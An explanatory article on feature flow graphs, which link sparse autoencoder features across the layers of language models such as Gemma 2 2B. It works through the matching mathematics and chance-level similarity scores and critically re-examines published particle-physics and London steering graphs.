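# Feature flow graphs: linking sparse autoencoder features through the layers of a transformer

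## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and why link features from different layers?

A feature flow graph is a map of how a single concept develops inside a language model as the model processes text. Each node is a feature, a direction in the model's internal activations that a tool called a sparse autoencoder has found. Each edge joins a feature at one layer to a close counterpart at a neighbouring layer or in one of the blocks inside a layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by studying their internals, use these graphs to see how a concept forms and to choose which directions to adjust to change the model's output. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version built from correlations between activations. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and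 Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) compares the directions themselves, which requires no text data, and adds the blocks inside each layer to the graph.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, the small Google model that Laptev and colleagues used for their main experiments, has 26 layers and vectors with 2,304 entries. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small conventional network that works on each token separately. Each block reads the vector and adds its output to it.

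Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, a view that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If $R_L$ is the stream after layer $L$, and $A_L$ and $M_L$ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks, then

$$R_L = R_{L-1} + A_L + M_L$$

Suppose the stream vector had two entries instead of 2,304 and arrived at a layer as (3, 0). If attention adds (0, 1) and the MLP adds (0, 0.5), it leaves as (3, 1.5). The 3 remains because neither attention nor the MLP changed the first entry. In general, a direction that an early block writes stays in the stream until a later block cancels it. The additions also mean that anything in $R_L$ came from the previous stream, attention, the MLP, or some mixture of them.

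### What the autoencoder learns

Each entry of the vector usually doesn't stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works fairly well as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

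A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It is a wide, shallow network that takes an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$, turns it into a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{dec}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

The number $z_i$ is the activation strength of feature $i$ on this token. Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ is the feature's encoder direction, the vector that the autoencoder compares with the activation to detect the feature. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is its decoder direction, the vector that the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation. The second equation is therefore a sum of decoder directions, weighted by the activation strengths, plus a constant. The columns of $W_{dec}$ together form the SAE's dictionary.

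As Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead*, training has two competing goals, which are to rebuild the original vector closely and to keep few features active. The function $\sigma$ enforces the second, and two versions of it matter for flow graphs.

- **JumpReLU** gives every feature its own learned threshold. A value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a value below it becomes zero.
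- **TopK** keeps the $K$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero.

If three features have raw values 0.4, 2.1 and 1.3, JumpReLU with thresholds 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 returns 0, 2.1 and 0, while TopK with $K=2$ returns 0, 2.1 and 1.3. Under TopK, a feature can become inactive merely because others grew stronger, whereas JumpReLU compares each feature only with its own threshold. Under JumpReLU, a feature just above its threshold drops to zero after a small decrease, so "inactive" means only "below the threshold", and the feature's direction may still be present in the activation at nearly the same strength.

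### Public dictionaries, and what they miss

Training good dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so most work on flow graphs uses public ones. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a set of JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at three positions per layer (attention output, MLP output, residual stream), and for a few layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million features. The narrowest dictionaries have about 16,000 features each, roughly seven times the number of dimensions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. Google has since released Gemma Scope 2, which according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

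*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) is the counterpart for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The team trained 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions per layer, and two widths (about 32,000 and 128,000 features). The dictionaries at the fourth position are transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict an MLP block's output from its input. The team trained with TopK at $K=50$, then replaced TopK with a threshold that keeps 50 features active on average, partly so that no feature would stay off just because other features were stronger.

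No dictionary rebuilds the activation perfectly. The difference, $\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}$, is the reconstruction error. One can measure it as a share of the activation's variance, or put the rebuilt vector in place of the original and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. When He and colleagues made this substitution at layer 15 with a 128,000-feature dictionary, the model's loss rose by 0.162. The two measures can disagree. Lieberum and colleagues found that the share of unexplained variance was about the same at all three positions, yet the loss rose most when they replaced the residual stream. They conjecture that any single block contributes only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in that block's output is a small error for the rest of the network.

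A feature without a counterpart at the next layer may have vanished, or the next layer's SAE may have failed to learn it, leaving it in that SAE's error. In GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing directions in the next layer's error and saw no sign of them. This is some evidence against the second explanation, but it comes from one small model and one set of SAEs.

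### Two directions for one feature

A feature's encoder and decoder directions can differ. Lieberum and colleagues start with the same vector for both, then let training move them apart. Separate directions help when the decoder directions of different features overlap. Suppose feature 1 has decoder direction (1, 0), feature 2 has (0.6, 0.8), and the activation contains only feature 2 at strength 2, so it is (1.2, 1.6). Its dot product with (1, 0) is 1.2, so feature 1 appears active although it is absent. Its dot product with (1, −0.75) is 0, and this encoder direction still gives 1 when only feature 1 is present at strength 1.

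In trained SAEs, a feature's encoder and decoder directions seem to differ. A comment under the LessWrong post *toy models of feature absorption in saes* quotes Anthropic's account of its own SAEs, in which features with similar decoder (dictionary) vectors had encoder weights offset in a way that prevented crosstalk. The offset could also be an artefact of the sparsity penalty, which is lower when a general feature stays inactive wherever a more specific one can replace it. One proposal in that discussion is to tie the encoder and decoder directions together again in SAEs trained on real language models and see whether the features become easier to interpret.

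A feature can be described by which inputs activate it or by where its direction lies among the others. He and colleagues call these the encoder view and the decoder view. Laptev and colleagues use the decoder view to link features, so two linked features add nearly the same vector to the activation. Finding out whether they also fire on the same tokens takes an experiment.

### An unrelated number at every layer

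Researchers usually train the SAE for each position in the network separately, so training doesn't match the features in one dictionary to those in the next. The order of features within a dictionary is also arbitrary, because the SAE would work exactly the same if one shuffled the decoder's columns and applied the same shuffle to the encoder's rows, biases and thresholds. Feature 500 at layer 12 therefore has no particular relation to feature 500 at layer 13, and the layer-12 dictionary contains no information about which features represent its concepts in later layers.

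Balcells and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 small: a feature for panic that turns up in six consecutive layers under six different numbers.

| Layer / index | Automatic description | Correlation with the match in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0/21891 | Terms related to panic and anxiety | 0.97 |
| 1/19235 | Phrases related to feelings of intense fear or alarm | 0.99 |
| 2/20272 | Instances of the word "panic" | 0.99 |
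| 3/18762 | Words related to feelings of fear or distress | 0.99 |
| 4/17895 | Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis | 0.98 |
| 5/21017 | Words related to the concept of panic | 0.96 |

Laptev and colleagues study features in the blocks inside each layer as well as in the residual stream, and label each feature layer/module/index. For example, 24/res/14548 is feature 14548 in the residual stream after layer 24, and 7/mlp/6110 is feature 6110 of the MLP output in layer 7. Numbering starts at zero, so Gemma 2 2B has layers 0 to 25. A label identifies a feature only within a given dictionary, because Gemma Scope offers several dictionaries for the same position, with different widths and degrees of sparsity.

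The descriptions in the table come from Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up SAE features. A language model (GPT-3.5 for this set) wrote them by summarising the tokens that activate each feature most strongly. They are convenient but can be wrong. Balcells and colleagues caught several mistakes when tightly correlated features had descriptions that did not fit together. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe and grade 768 features from the 20 passages that activated each one most, then checked a subset by hand. About 10% showed no discernible pattern, and they acknowledge that the method does not test how a feature behaves when it is only weakly active. The title of a 2025 paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, suggests a broader problem.

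The panic feature's descriptions change from anxiety to a single word to a sense of crisis, while the correlations stay near 0.97. A reader who had only the descriptions might conclude that the concept was changing from layer to layer, when most of the variation is probably noise from the describer. This noise is the first thing to rule out when a flow graph appears to show a meaning drifting. Neuronpedia's coverage also has gaps. Laptev and colleagues had no descriptions for Llama Scope or for the attention SAEs they trained themselves.

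### Comparing directions

To link features without relying on their numbers or descriptions, one needs a measure of how alike two vectors are. Cosine similarity is the standard one. Multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

- (3, 4) and (4, 3): (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, nearly the same direction.
- (3, 4) and (−4, 3): (−12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0, at right angles.

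The value ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) changes neither result. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope scale every decoder direction to length 1, so the division can be skipped.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so even a modest cosine similarity is informative. He and colleagues placed about 32,000 random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, and the most similar pair had a similarity of only 0.09. With four times as many directions, the highest was 0.10. By contrast, in a group of 36 real features about wars, pandemics and other disasters, even the two farthest apart had a similarity of 0.28. The researchers note that cosine similarity does not measure meaning directly, although features with high similarity tend to have similar interpretations. The directions a model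 uses are probably not spread evenly, so random directions are an easy baseline to beat, and a score slightly above 0.1 is weak evidence that two features are related.

A search for the most similar feature always returns a result, even if the other dictionary has no feature for that concept. For example, in the wider Llama Scope dictionary at layer 15, He and colleagues found a feature that fires only on Brexit. The closest feature in the narrower dictionaries was a general one for historical movements.

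The comparison also requires both vectors to be in the same space. Residual-stream directions at different layers share a space with each other and with the outputs that the blocks add to the stream. The attention SAEs in Gemma Scope are an exception, because Lieberum and colleagues trained them on activations from before the block's final linear step, which have 2,048 dimensions instead of 2,304. Laptev and colleagues therefore had to train their own attention SAEs.

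The Gemma Scope paper lists matching persistent features across adjacent layers as an open problem. Consider feature 24/res/14548, which according to Neuronpedia responds to terms from particle physics. Its dictionary gives the tokens on which it fires and the vector it adds at layer 24. But the dictionary doesn't show whether that vector was already in the residual stream at layer 23 or the MLP in layer 24 wrote it, or whether anything like it survives at layer 25. A flow graph is meant to show where any given feature came from and what happens to it in later layers.

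## How is a feature flow graph built?

The residual-stream equation implies that a feature's direction at layer $L$ was either already in the previous stream or written by the layer's attention or MLP block. The method that Laptev and colleagues presented at ICML in July 2025 therefore searches three dictionaries for each feature, from the SAEs for the previous residual stream, the layer's MLP output and its attention output. It finds the closest direction in each dictionary, then moves to the match in the previous stream and repeats the search from there.

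### One step back

Let $\mathbf{f}$ be the decoder direction of the feature under study (the target), and let $P$ stand for one of the three positions: $R$ for the previous residual stream, $M$ for the MLP output and $A$ for the attention output. Each column of $W_{dec}^{(P)}$ is the decoder direction of one feature at that position. All these vectors have length 1, so a dot product is already a cosine similarity. The score and the matched feature are

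$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \left(\mathbf{f}\cdot W^{(P)}_{dec,\,:,k}\right), \qquad j^{(P)} = \arg\max_k \left(\mathbf{f}\cdot W^{(P)}_{dec,\,:,k}\right)$$

The score $s^{(P)}$ is the highest similarity at position $P$, and $j^{(P)}$ is the index of the feature with that similarity, which is the target's predecessor at $P$. With 16,384 features in each dictionary, finding a target's three predecessors takes 49,152 dot products.

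A case with three entries per vector is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the dictionaries contain these directions:

- previous residual stream: (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1)
- MLP output: (0, 1, 0)
- attention output: (0, 0, 1)

The target is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Its dot products with the two residual features are 0.8 and 0, so $s^{(R)} = 0.8$ and the predecessor is (1, 0, 0). The MLP feature gives $s^{(M)} = 0.6$, and the attention feature gives $s^{(A)} = 0$. The target is exactly 0.8 times the residual feature plus 0.6 times the MLP feature, as one would expect if the MLP had modified a direction already in the stream.

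Laptev and colleagues distinguish four patterns of scores. The table applies them to the toy dictionaries, counting a score of 0.5 or more as high.

| Reading | Pattern of scores | Suggested origin | Toy target | $s^{(R)}$, $s^{(M)}$, $s^{(A)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over | $s^{(R)}$ high, the others low | The feature was already in the previous stream | (1, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Processed | $s^{(R)}$ high, and $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$ high | The feature existed and a block changed it | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.8, 0.6, 0 |
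| Newborn | $s^{(R)}$ low, $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$ high | A block created the feature | (0, 1, 0) | 0, 1, 0 |
| Unexplained | All three low | No single feature accounts for it | (−1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

They word these readings cautiously (a feature "likely" existed before, or "may be" newborn), and the toy dictionaries show some reasons for the caution.

The rule leaves the target (−1, 0, 0) unexplained, although this target is the exact reverse of an existing residual feature. The rule takes the highest similarity and ignores large negative ones. This makes sense when looking for a continuation, because SAE activations are never negative and a feature can't add its own reverse. But the search also misses cases where a block writes the reverse of a direction to erase it.

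A feature can also be unexplained because it has many sources. If the target is an equal blend of $m$ earlier features at right angles to each other, its similarity to each is $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.71 for two sources, 0.5 for four and 0.25 for sixteen. With sixteen sources, every score is low even though the earlier features together account for the target completely.

"Processed" covers two situations that one might want to distinguish. In the worked example, the MLP added a different direction from the one in the residual stream. If the MLP dictionary also contained (1, 0, 0), the target (1, 0, 0) would score 1 for both the residual stream and the MLP. It would then count as processed in the table, although the MLP only adds more of the same direction. The similarity between the two predecessors distinguishes the cases, since it is 1 when the MLP repeats the direction and 0 in the worked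 example.

A feature's scores are the same for every text, but Laptev and colleagues found that the predecessors active alongside it changed with the context and the token. A label such as "newborn" therefore describes where the feature's direction has a close counterpart, and on some tokens the model may still build the feature in another way.

### Matching a whole dictionary at once

The same search can run for every feature in a dictionary with one matrix multiplication. Laptev and colleagues define a transition matrix from position $A$ to position $B$ (here $A$ is any starting position, such as the stream after layer $L$, and not necessarily attention):

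$$\mathbf{T}^{(A\to B)} = \mathbb{I}_{x>0}\left(\mathrm{top}_k\left(W_{dec}^{(A)\mathsf{T}}\, W_{dec}^{(B)}\right)\right)$$

The product inside the brackets is a table of similarities, with one row for each feature at $A$ and one column for each feature at $B$. In each row, $\mathrm{top}_k$ keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The indicator $\mathbb{I}_{x>0}$ then turns every positive value into 1. For example, the row (0.62, 0.15, 0.48) becomes (1, 0, 0) with $k=1$ and (1, 0, 1) with $k=2$.

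For the flow graphs they set $k=1$, so each feature gets one predecessor at each position. Nothing stops two features from getting the same one. Take three later features, (0.8, 0.6, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and match them against the two residual features from the toy case:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0\\ 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

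The top two rows have their 1 in the same column, so two later features share a predecessor. This many-to-one matching suits cases where one general feature gives rise to several specific ones. A one-to-one matching by permutation would have to match each specific feature to a different earlier feature. However, if both dictionaries have 16,384 features and two later ones share a predecessor, at least one earlier feature has no successor.

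How often one-to-one matching and a free search for the highest cosine similarity disagree depends on the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs trained from different random seeds. When one-to-one matching gave a feature the same partner by encoder and by decoder, that partner was usually about as close as the one the free search found. When the free search found a closer partner, one-to-one matching had already assigned that partner to another feature.

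The 0s and 1s of the transition matrix also don't show how good each match was. A link with similarity 0.2 looks the same as one with 0.95, so one has to store the similarity scores alongside the matrix.

### Why the search runs backward

Matching can also run forward, from a feature at layer $L-1$ to its closest counterpart at layer $L$. The earlier graph by Balcells and colleagues links features to their most similar neighbours in the next layer. Laptev and colleagues match backward because they mainly want to know where a feature came from, and they consider forward matching less useful for finding new or changed features.

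Suppose the earlier layer has one relevant feature, (1, 0), and the later layer has three: (0.96, 0.28), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Searching forward from (1, 0) finds only the closest match, (0.96, 0.28), and misses the other two. Searching backward from each later feature gives scores of 0.96, 0.8 and 0, so it covers all three and shows that the previous stream doesn't account for (0, 1). But the backward search can miss a feature that disappears after layer $L-1$, because that feature may not be the closest match for any later feature.

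Forward matching is the natural choice when the aim is to find later copies of something. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used it to set up SAEs that cover several layers at once. They started with the earliest layer, and each time they picked a feature they crossed off its closest counterparts in the later dictionaries, so that the combined dictionary wouldn't contain the same concept several times. (Their similarity measure was the dot product of the earlier decoder direction with the later encoder direction.)

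### Joining the steps

The full procedure for one starting feature is short:

1. Compute the three scores for the feature and note its three predecessors.
2. Draw an edge from each predecessor to the feature, with the score attached.
3. Move to the residual predecessor at the previous layer and repeat, down to layer 0.
4. To cover the layers above the starting feature, search forward for the closest feature in the next residual dictionary, and score each feature found this way against its own predecessors.
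5. Delete the edges whose scores are too low.

In Gemma 2 2B, this gives a chain of up to 26 residual features, one per layer, with up to 52 MLP and attention features attached. Building the graph takes roughly 1.3 million dot products, which any modern computer can do quickly. Training the SAEs takes much more computation.

Laptev and colleagues build the chain from single-layer steps because a feature's meaning can change a lot over many layers, making distant layers hard to match directly. They multiply the transition matrices of neighbouring layers. With $k=1$, each matrix assigns one predecessor to every feature, and so does the product. Chains traced back through the layers can therefore merge but never split. If two features at layer 20 share a predecessor at layer 19, they also share every earlier predecessor in the residual stream. A graph traced from one feature has a single chain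 of residual-stream features, even if several earlier features contributed to the concept.

The search also stops at each MLP or attention feature. The decoder direction of an MLP feature is what the block writes, and the graph has no edge from whatever in the stream made the block write it. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for such links in Pythia-160M, a small research model, by removing a feature from the stream after layer 7 and measuring how much a feature in the MLP output of layer 8 changed. In 92% of the 4,096 pairs that ranked highest in an earlier screening, the MLP feature dropped by at least two standard deviations. These links can therefore be strong, but the figure is little evidence of how common they are, because the screening favoured pairs that were likely to be connected.

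### All dictionaries have to share one space

The search works only because every block adds its output to the same residual stream, which makes directions from different points in the network comparable. Ge, Zhu and colleagues relied on this for an earlier method of tracing connections in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024). They trained SAEs on everything that writes into GPT-2's residual stream (the word embeddings and the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks), so they could express a stream activation in terms of features from earlier modules.

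The attention SAEs of Gemma Scope don't fit this scheme, because Lieberum and colleagues trained them on activations from before the end of the attention block. The model joins the outputs of the block's parallel heads into one vector, multiplies it by a matrix that brings it to the stream's width, and normalises the result with RMSNorm before adding it to the stream. The attention SAEs describe the joined vector before the multiplication and normalisation, whereas the MLP SAEs describe the MLP's output after its normalisation.

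In principle, one could pass each of those attention directions through the final matrix and compare the result with the stream. Laptev and colleagues instead followed Gemma Scope's training procedure to train a new JumpReLU SAE for each of the 26 layers, on the attention output just before the model adds it to the stream.

That decision affects how far one can trust $s^{(A)}$. Laptev and colleagues rarely found attention features as active predecessors in Gemma, but such features are common in Llama Scope, whose attention SAEs He and colleagues trained on the output of each attention layer. Laptev and colleagues suspect that they didn't train their own attention SAEs well enough. So when $s^{(A)}$ is low in a graph of Gemma 2 2B, attention may still have contributed in a direction that the dictionary missed.

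The newer Gemma Scope 2 has the same problem because McDougall and colleagues again trained the attention SAEs on activations from before the final matrix. Attention links in Gemma 3 therefore need a workaround.

Even with a shared space, a low score can come from the SAEs rather than the model. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained on the same activations at the same position and found that they learned partly different features. The average similarity between two such dictionaries fell as the dictionaries grew and as more features were active per token, and it rose with longer training. So a feature at layer 12 could lack a close match at layer 11 even if nothing in the residual stream changed between them.

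### How high a score does chance produce?

The search would return a best match even for a dictionary of random directions, so interpreting a score requires knowing how high scores can get by chance.

Take a fixed unit vector $\mathbf{f}$ in $d$ dimensions and draw another unit vector at random. Their dot product is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For Gemma 2 2B, $d = 2304$, so the standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.02. Now draw $N$ such vectors and keep the highest dot product. When $N$ is large, the highest of $N$ roughly normal values lies about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the average, so the expected best score is approximately

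$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 16384}{2304}} = \sqrt{\frac{19.4}{2304}} \approx 0.09$$

The formula slightly overestimates at this size, and the true average is nearer 0.08. Dictionary width has little effect on this floor because it enters the formula through a logarithm. With a million features instead of 16,384, the floor rises only to 0.11. The number of dimensions matters more, since cutting it to a quarter doubles the floor.

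Across a whole layer, 16,384 random targets and 16,384 random candidates form about 268 million pairs, and the same formula gives about 0.13 for the highest score among them. A score above 0.15 would therefore be very unusual if the directions were random.

Decoder directions in real dictionaries aren't random, and several things raise the floor, which is the similarity expected for the best match between unrelated features. Activations tend to vary much more along some directions than others, and SAE features follow the activations. If the features effectively occupied 576 dimensions instead of 2,304, the floor would be 0.18. Features may also share a component. Suppose every decoder direction in both dictionaries had a similarity of 0.4 to one shared direction and were otherwise random. Any two of them would then have an average similarity of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the expected best match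 would be around 0.24, so the best match between unrelated features would pass a threshold of 0.15 nearly every time.

Groups of related concepts, such as the disaster features in Llama Scope, raise the scores of wrong matches further. If a feature about a particular war has no counterpart in the previous layer, the search will probably return another disaster feature with a score far above the random floor. This is a worse problem for a flow graph than noise, because the wrong match has a plausible description, so the reader has no obvious reason to doubt it.

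Laptev and colleagues don't report a chance level for their scores. A useful one would be the typical best score between features on unrelated subjects. It would need to be measured separately for each pair of dictionaries, because it could differ between the MLP and the residual stream and between early and late layers.

### Where to draw the line

The four readings depend on the threshold for a high score. At a threshold of 0.5, the toy target with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0 counts as processed. At 0.7, its MLP score of 0.6 is low, so it counts as carried over.

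According to Laptev and colleagues the thresholds are specific to each layer, but they give no formula for choosing them. The values they do report are round numbers, and they differ from one use to the next:

| Use | Residual links | Module links |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs for steering towards a topic | 0.5 | 0.15 (MLP and attention) |
| Published graph of feature 24/res/14548 | no threshold reported | 0.25 (MLP) |

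In the steering task, they built each graph in both directions from a feature at layer 12 and cut it wherever $s^{(R)}$ fell below 0.5, leaving a run of consecutive layers in which each feature resembled its predecessor. They then removed MLP and attention features with scores under 0.15. A residual link below its threshold ends the chain, whereas a module link below its threshold only removes one side node. That may be why the module threshold is so much lower, although 0.15 is also low enough to let in matches that mean very little.

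The steering rule would cut the published graph of 24/res/14548 in two places. Its residual feature at layer 7 has $s^{(M)} = 0.82$ and $s^{(R)} = 0.3$, and the one at layer 17 has 0.79 and 0.48. Both residual scores are under 0.5, so the rule would label both features newborn, while Laptev and colleagues call them processed. Either label is defensible for a score like 0.3, which is well above chance and well below a close match, but the choice changes the feature's history in the graph.

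Droste and colleagues provide a rough check on what a threshold achieves. In Pythia-160M they collected 262,735 combinations in which a residual feature after layer 7 and an MLP feature in layer 8 jointly predicted a residual feature after layer 8. They then removed the MLP feature's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the later residual feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations. Their counts give the following rates:

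| Similarity between the MLP feature and the later residual feature | Combinations | Share with a strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 3,211 | 70% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 2,644 | 61% |
| below 0.5 | 256,880 | 13% |

A high score is therefore informative, and lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 loses little. But most of the strong effects are in the bottom row, because it has so many more combinations. In 88% of the strong cases, neither the earlier residual feature nor the MLP feature reached a similarity of 0.7 with the later feature, and in 62% neither reached 0.4. In Gemma 3 4B the figures were lower, at 54% and 19%, but the team tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked combinations there. A threshold low enough to include these cases would also let in a great many links that have no strong effect.

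## What do the finished graphs show?

Laptev and colleagues describe three finished graphs from Gemma 2 2B, which they call some of the interesting ones they found. They give the most detail on the graph for 24/res/14548, the particle-physics feature. It has 26 residual-stream features, one per layer, and nine MLP features, which remained after the team dropped those with scores under 0.25. It has no attention features.

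### From measurements to gauge theory

The table lists about half of the layers, with Neuronpedia's descriptions shortened.

| Layer | Residual feature | MLP feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14403: neglect or care in families | 12987: quotation marks and dialogue |
| 1 | 13755: metaphor, scientific terms for variables | 16168: astronomical phenomena |
| 4 | 11935: particle physics and interactions | |
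| 6 | 2452: Dark Matter detection and experiments | |
| 7 | 16335: particle physics measurements | 6110: datasets and classification |
| 11 | 7614: W and Z bosons | |
| 12 | 2812: statistics and measurements on quarks | |
| 16 | 10649: metrics from particle physics experiments | |
| 17 | 8130: gauge bosons and their interactions | 8454: gauge theories |
| 20 | 12523: particle physics and the Standard Model | 601: quantum mechanics |
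| 21 | 14511: fundamental physics | 594: classifications, data and performance metrics |
| 24 | 14548: particle physics, Standard Model parameters | 11342: theoretical physics |
| 25 | 1646: measurements and the Standard Model | |

Laptev and colleagues divide this history into three stretches. In layers 1 to 6, the features mostly concern experiments, data and physics in general. At layer 7, an MLP feature enters and the theme narrows to measurements in particle physics. At layer 17, a second MLP feature enters and the theme moves to gauge bosons (the particles that carry forces), then to the Standard Model, the theory that describes them.

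The descriptions support a shift from experiment to theory, with exceptions. The word "measurements" appears in the descriptions of seven of the ten residual features from layers 7 to 16, and in only two of the nine from layer 17 on. However, one of those two is the last feature in the graph. The MLP feature at layer 21 concerns data and performance metrics, which doesn't fit the team's remark that the late MLP features are more theoretical. A feature for particles and their interactions also appears as early as layer 4.

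The layer 0 features, one for neglect or care in families and one for quotation marks, have no plausible connection with particle physics. They are in the graph because the search always returns a match, however poor. The lineage probably begins after layer 0, but the published account doesn't include enough scores to tell where.

### Processed or newborn?

The MLP entries at layers 7 and 17 are the most informative points in the graph. Laptev and colleagues labeled both "processed", but "newborn" fits better because the MLP scores (0.82 and 0.79) are higher than the residual scores (0.30 and 0.48).

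Squaring the scores makes the difference easier to see, because the square of a cosine similarity is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other. The MLP feature accounts for 67% of the layer-7 feature and the earlier residual feature for 9%. At layer 17 the shares are 62% and 23%. If the two predecessors are at right angles to each other, together they cover 76% of the feature at layer 7 and 85% at layer 17, and the rest matches neither. The word "processed" is therefore defensible at layer 17 but hard to justify at layer 7, where the MLP feature's share is more than seven times as large as the earlier residual feature's.

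The team bases the label partly on what the features mean. They suggest that the MLP added something slightly new to an existing theme and perhaps replaced the vague idea of experimentation. To replace it, however, the MLP would have to cancel the old direction, and the search can't detect this because it ignores negative similarities. The feature descriptions also fit this account poorly. Features 7/mlp/6110 and 7/res/16335 have a similarity of 0.82, so they add nearly the same vector, yet one description concerns datasets in statistics and machine learning and the other particle physics. At least one description is probably inaccurate or too narrow.

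Droste and colleagues lean towards the other label. They hypothesize that when an MLP feature closely resembles a later residual feature, the MLP feature creates the residual one. But the MLP could have written a new direction at layer 7 in response to the Dark Matter feature at layer 6. The computation behind the direction would then depend on the earlier theme, even though the direction itself was newborn. The graph has no edge from the residual stream into the MLP, so it can't show whether this happened.

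The label matters because the residual cut-off that Laptev and colleagues use for steering would break up the lineage. A graph from 24/res/14548 would cover only layers 17 to 25. The stretch about measurements would belong to a separate lineage, and layers 0 to 6 to a third, perhaps with further breaks. The drift from experiment to theory therefore happens at one of the weak links. A more mundane explanation for it is that the model has one feature for experimental results and another for gauge bosons, and the search stepped from the second to the first because nothing closer was available.

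### The London graph

Laptev and colleagues also use graphs to explain the effects of steering a model. Their main example is feature 12/res/14455, which according to Neuronpedia responds to mentions of London. They had read that strong steering towards this feature makes Gemma write about fashion, design and exhibitions. The first half of its graph contains features about fashion, and two later features, 17/res/9260 and 18/res/2010, are about conferences, which they connect with shows and exhibitions. They conclude that the London feature contains the meaning of its predecessors, and that one might read the whole graph as being about fashion and design exhibitions in London.

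The observation comes from *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024), and the details there weaken the argument considerably. The fashion text did not come from adding the London feature's decoder direction. Of the three steering methods compared, that one did worst on London. Its best score was 0.0061 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how much the text is about the topic with how coherent it is. Even at high strengths, its output did not mention London.

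The fashion text came from their own method, SAE-targeted steering. They took 50,000 steering vectors, let the model write text under each one, and measured how much the average activation of every layer-12 feature changed in that text. Then they fitted a linear function $\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{x}M + \mathbf{b}$, which predicts these changes $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ from a steering vector $\mathbf{x}$. For a target feature $j$ they steer with

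$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{M\mathbf{b}}{\lVert M\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

scaled to length 1. The first term is the direction with the largest predicted effect on feature $j$, and the second subtracts side effects that steering tends to have whatever the target. For London this vector scored 0.5380. Two vectors that differ that much in their effects can't be nearly parallel, and a flow graph built from decoder directions describes only the one that failed to produce any London text, let alone any fashion.

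The second term could also explain the fashion theme. When Chalnev and colleagues steered with $-M\mathbf{b}$ alone, almost every sample at strength 100 contained a proper noun. Two of the four samples they print are about film or pop music, and one of these mentions a video shot in London. This term is part of every vector their method produces and does not depend on the London feature's ancestry. It might push the model towards culture news in general, while the first term supplies the city. Web text also often mentions London together with fashion and exhibitions, so a model steered too strongly may produce that combination without any contribution from earlier layers. Nobody has tested either explanation.

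Even without the mix-up over vectors, the explanation would be weak, because Laptev and colleagues already knew the outcome when they looked for a match among the automatic descriptions. A graph from layer 12 has twelve earlier residual features, each with possible MLP and attention features, and the team also counted features from layers 17 and 18 as support. With that many descriptions to choose from, it isn't very surprising that one relates to exhibitions. If we applied the same reasoning to the particle-physics graph, we would predict that strongly steering 24/res/14548 produces text about family neglect.

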